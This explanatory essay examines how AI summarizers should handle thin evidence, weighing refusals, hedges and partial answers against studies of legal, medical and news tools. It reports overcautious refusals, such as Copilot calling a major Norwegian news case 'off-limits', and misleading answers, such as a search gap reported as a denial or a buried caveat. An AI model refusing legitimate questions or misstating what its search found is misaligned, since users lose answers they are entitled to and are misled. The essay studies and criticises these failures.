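Human experts were more careful than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The comparison didn't include the Claude models, which had generally done best on the abstracts.

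The researchers measured whether a summary made broader claims than its source, not whether those claims were wrong. If dozens of trials support a drug, "the drug reduces pain" is fair even in a summary of one of them. The same statement is misleading if that trial is the only one. A developer can reduce the risk by requiring the summarizer to state how many studies and patients each conclusion depends on. Ordinary software can check that these numbers are included.

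### Who is responsible for the judgement

In 2025 Cochrane and three other organizations that produce or support research reviews agreed on rules for using AI. In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) write that reviewers are ultimately responsible for their reviews, that humans should oversee any AI the reviewers use, and that reviewers should report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements".

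Deciding that the studies are too few or too weak is one of those judgements, so if a tool rates the evidence as sufficient, the reviewers should disclose that and be ready to defend the rating themselves. The statement also asks developers to publish enough information for reviewers to decide whether a tool is suitable. Here, the useful information would be how often the tool rates evidence as conclusive when experts consider it uncertain.

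These rules apply to people who write research reviews. They don't require a company to have its chatbot tell a patient that its answer depends on two small trials.

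## What does refusing cost, and what should the reader see instead?

A patient who asks about a treatment tested in only two small trials learns more from a careful description of those trials than from a refusal. A refusal can also leave a false impression. If the sources support anything useful, a short answer with a note on what is missing will usually do less harm than a refusal or a confident summary.

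### Who loses the answers

A rule that requires three independent outlets works acceptably for national politics, but it shuts out any town with one newspaper. A rare disease may have only a few dozen case reports, so a summarizer that requires several large studies will never discuss it. The patients asking may also have a doctor who has never seen a case. Speakers of small languages have fewer pages to retrieve. A developer could account for these cases by penalizing such refusals more heavily (a higher *r* in the refusal rule), but a single threshold tuned on popular requests won't make that adjustment.

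Sometimes the evidence exists in a language the user can't read. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, says the only page debunking one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that an AI tool found it and told him what it contained. A system that searched only in English would have had to refuse.

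People who get no answer may also turn to a forum, a less careful chatbot or the website that started the rumour. It is unclear how often this happens, but the risk is greatest in a data void, where the alternatives are poor. Anyone who wants to suppress a true story can plant pages that contradict it, so that a cautious system refuses to answer.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (BBC and European Broadcasting Union, 2025) lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault. In its main example, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small rural town is accused of abusing patients. Copilot replied that the topic was "off-limits", although the case had been one of Norway's biggest news stories for a year and NRK had covered it intensively.

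The toolkit attributes such refusals to guardrails, so its criticism applies to policy refusals, not to systems that report finding too little. But its general standards also apply when sources are thin. Under these standards, an assistant should give the relevant facts and viewpoints, support every key claim with a source, and convey how certain each statement is. An assistant with thin sources can meet all three by reporting what it found and stating how limited that is.

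### When silence looks like an answer

People and AI systems can both mistake a missing answer for a negative one. Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, and answered that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not.

The search may also have failed. Perplexity's answer to Portugal's public broadcaster, RTP, was that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published several relevant articles. A summarizer has only the results of its search, so it should write "I found no report", not "there is no report".

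Failing to mention missing data can also distort a number. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the cited source, only 29 of those events had enough data to judge. Climate change had therefore intensified 86% of the events that researchers could assess, but a reader of ChatGPT's answer would calculate 11%.

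Lists are especially prone to this problem. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial tools that survey the laws of all 50 American states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with a list compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the listed laws, but half of its positive answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI made far fewer false claims but found only 29% of the laws.

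One question was whether a state can recover overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Alabama has such a law, but Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list, and a lawyer would naturally conclude that it has none. Such omissions often came from the search. On 24 questions, Lexis+ AI changed half of its answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

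The government's list had the same flaw. The researchers' tool, STARA, reported 181 laws missing from the list, and 135 of them were real. A survey can avoid misleading readers by giving every state one of three labels: the tool found the law, it found a text that rules the law out, or it found nothing.

### The trade-off in legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led team asked three commercial legal research tools more than 200 questions and graded the answers by hand. A response counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, answered irrelevantly, or answered correctly without citing a source. The first three columns below come from the journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), and the last is calculated from them.

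| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI refused most often, but its answers were no more trustworthy than Westlaw's. It refused because it searches a small library, limited to articles by the company's own lawyers, and not because it could better predict which questions it would get wrong. Refusing makes the remaining answers more trustworthy only if it removes more bad answers than good ones.

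Ask Practical Law AI's restraint still had some value. Suppose a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, and an incomplete answer does neither. On these questions, Ask Practical Law AI then does some net harm, but less than Westlaw's tool. Lexis+ AI does net good and also gave the fewest incomplete answers, so a better system can reduce both wrong and incomplete answers.

The grading rules sensibly made an exception for questions that rested on a false assumption. A refusal to answer one counted as correct if it included a statement that the tool had found no pertinent sources. Lexis+ AI could have given such a reply when the researchers asked, in a separate example, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Instead, the tool named a real case that another judge had decided.

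The researchers collected these answers between March and May 2024, and the tools have changed since. LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study also predates Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Vals AI's *VLAIR* has newer figures for other products. In July 2025, ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy on 200 questions. They seldom reported that they couldn't find the right documents. ChatGPT and Midpage did so eight times each, and Alexi did so twice. Graders sometimes gave partial credit for these replies because the explanation was useful in itself. As Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes, the market leaders are missing from the test, so it can't show whether they have improved.

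Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, isolates the choice between guessing and abstaining. The task is to identify which of several holdings (the legal points that cases decide) belongs to the case cited in each of 5,314 passages from American court opinions. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding for 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so for 30%. But Jev also abstained on 26% of the passages where the right holding was available, while each generative model abstained on fewer than 8%.

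Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks on the altered passages than the most careful generative model, but it made more than 660 additional needless abstentions on the others, or about five for each wrong pick avoided. (Its caution may also have prevented some errors on the unaltered passages, which would lower that ratio.) Demir points out that a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, whereas a needless abstention means an extra lookup for a lawyer, so five to one may be acceptable. The tradeoff is worse for someone with no lawyer, who can't easily look the answer up.

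Demir also tried accepting an answer only when a generative model and a decision model like Jev agreed, and sending everything else to a person. This halved the generative model's wrong citations. A law firm could work this way, but a free search engine has nobody to send the question to.

### Notices and links

Before it had AI Overviews, Google Search began warning users when results might be poor, rather than withholding them. In 2020 it began telling users when the results didn't seem to match their query well. In 2021 it added a notice for results that were changing quickly, telling users that reliable sources can take time to publish on a new topic. In 2022 it added a third notice for searches where it had little confidence in the overall quality of the results, which users could still see below the notice.

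These notices described the state of the evidence without taking a position on any claim. A summarizer could do the same and add the date and time, for example "As of 4 p.m. on May 3, police have not named a cause." People share screenshots and return to old chats, and without a date they can't tell that the notice may be out of date. The notice should also list what would provide the missing information, such as a police statement or the council's minutes.

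Showing only links is simpler but leaves the reader to deal with whatever the search found. NPR compared links with AI answers on false claims spread by foreign states. It counted a page of results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the false claim uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than links, and search engines' AI summaries failed more often. Replacing search summaries with links would therefore have helped on average, but replacing chatbot answers would have done harm.

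Microsoft seems to have chosen links over summaries for some of these searches. After NPR shared the queries that Bing's summaries had gotten wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Users no longer get the false summaries, but they don't get a correction either.

### Where to put the doubt

A company can also keep the summary and add a caveat. In the same test, someone asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point and described what the magazine had supposedly reported. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", that it couldn't find confirmation from the French or Ukrainian government.

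Le Point had never published the story. A video impersonating the magazine made the claim, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse making readers scroll through repeated disinformation first. NPR counted a response as a debunking only if it was right from the beginning, so this answer didn't qualify.

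Many people read only the first lines of an answer, and someone who copies a paragraph into a message will probably leave out a caveat that appears elsewhere. If doubt about the source changes what the reader should believe, the summarizer should state it in the first sentence. A minor uncertainty, such as whether a meeting lasted two hours or three, can wait until the summary mentions that detail.

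Moving Meta AI's caveat to the top would not have been enough. Readers would have learned that no government had confirmed the story, but they would still have believed that a well-known magazine had reported it. The caveat needed to address whether Le Point had published such a story at all. ChatGPT did better by questioning the source of its figures when asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan. According to NPR, it warned that the figures seemed to come from China's state media and linked accounts, not from audited data.

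The worst option is to hide a doubtful source but keep the claim. Magesh and colleagues noticed Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. They suspect the software suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, lawyers would get no link for the claims that most need checking.

### How readers respond to expressed doubt

Even a well-placed caveat helps only if it changes what people believe. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They apparently accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear,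 but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

The exact phrase can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise, but the difference between 4% and 96% is too large to be noise. An opening that makes nearly everyone ignore the answer works much like a refusal, so a system shouldn't attach it to answers that are probably right.

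Other experiments are less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, without making them more accurate. Presumably they became suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. A hedge helps people tell the two apart only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, so hedging also depends on good calibration.

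Stating a confidence level can even make matters worse. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own.

| What people saw | Accuracy, before and after | Their confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| AI answer with its stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

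The stated confidence added little to people's accuracy but made them much surer of themselves. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 6 points before they saw the AI's answer and by about 15 points afterwards. A summarizer that prints "90% confident" next to a thin summary could have the same effect on its readers.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), roughly 200 participants were slightly less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low. Explaining the uncertainty didn't measurably change their confidence or how much they felt they relied on the AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Marking it for the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and search the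 web less, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done.

Links have mixed effects too. The evidence review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when the support is weak. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a study of about 560 people, those who ran their own searches were more confident in judging true answers than those who saw a fixed set of results or none. So a summarizer might do more good by suggesting a search than by adding another link.

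In most of these experiments, the system gave an answer and said it was unsure. A partial summary leaves out the doubtful part and says that it is missing, so the results for "I'm not sure, but" may not carry over. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends first-person wording but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises companies to test them with their own users.

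### Three answers about the treasurer

The user has asked why the council dismissed its treasurer. With the same four pages, a confident summarizer might write:

> The council dismissed its treasurer because she stole public money. Several sources report the theft.

A partial summary could read:

> I searched on May 3 and found no page that gives the council's reason or confirms that it dismissed her. A council notice lists the treasurer's post as vacant. If the council publishes its meeting minutes, they may explain what happened.

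And a refusal could be as short as this:

> I'm sorry, but I can't answer that question.

The first answer is the most satisfying to read and by far the most harmful. It describes two copies of an anonymous accusation as several sources and gives theft as the council's reason, which no page does. Starting it with "I'm not sure, but" would make some readers more careful, but the treasurer's neighbours would still have read that she is a thief.

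The refusal doesn't accuse her of anything, but a user who believed that the council had dismissed her will go on believing it, and may suspect that the system is hiding the reason. The user also can't tell whether the topic is off-limits, the search failed or the council hasn't explained itself, so they don't know whether to try again next week.

The partial summary takes longer to read and still doesn't answer the question. But its first sentence corrects the assumption, its second gives the one fact the pages establish, and the rest tells the user where to look. It also limits its claim to what the search found, so it will still be true if the minutes are already online.

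It also leaves out the accusation. That is probably the better choice for a private person or a minor official, unless the user asks about the accusation directly.

If the user does ask, the summarizer should say in the same sentence that the accusation is anonymous and that no other page supports it.
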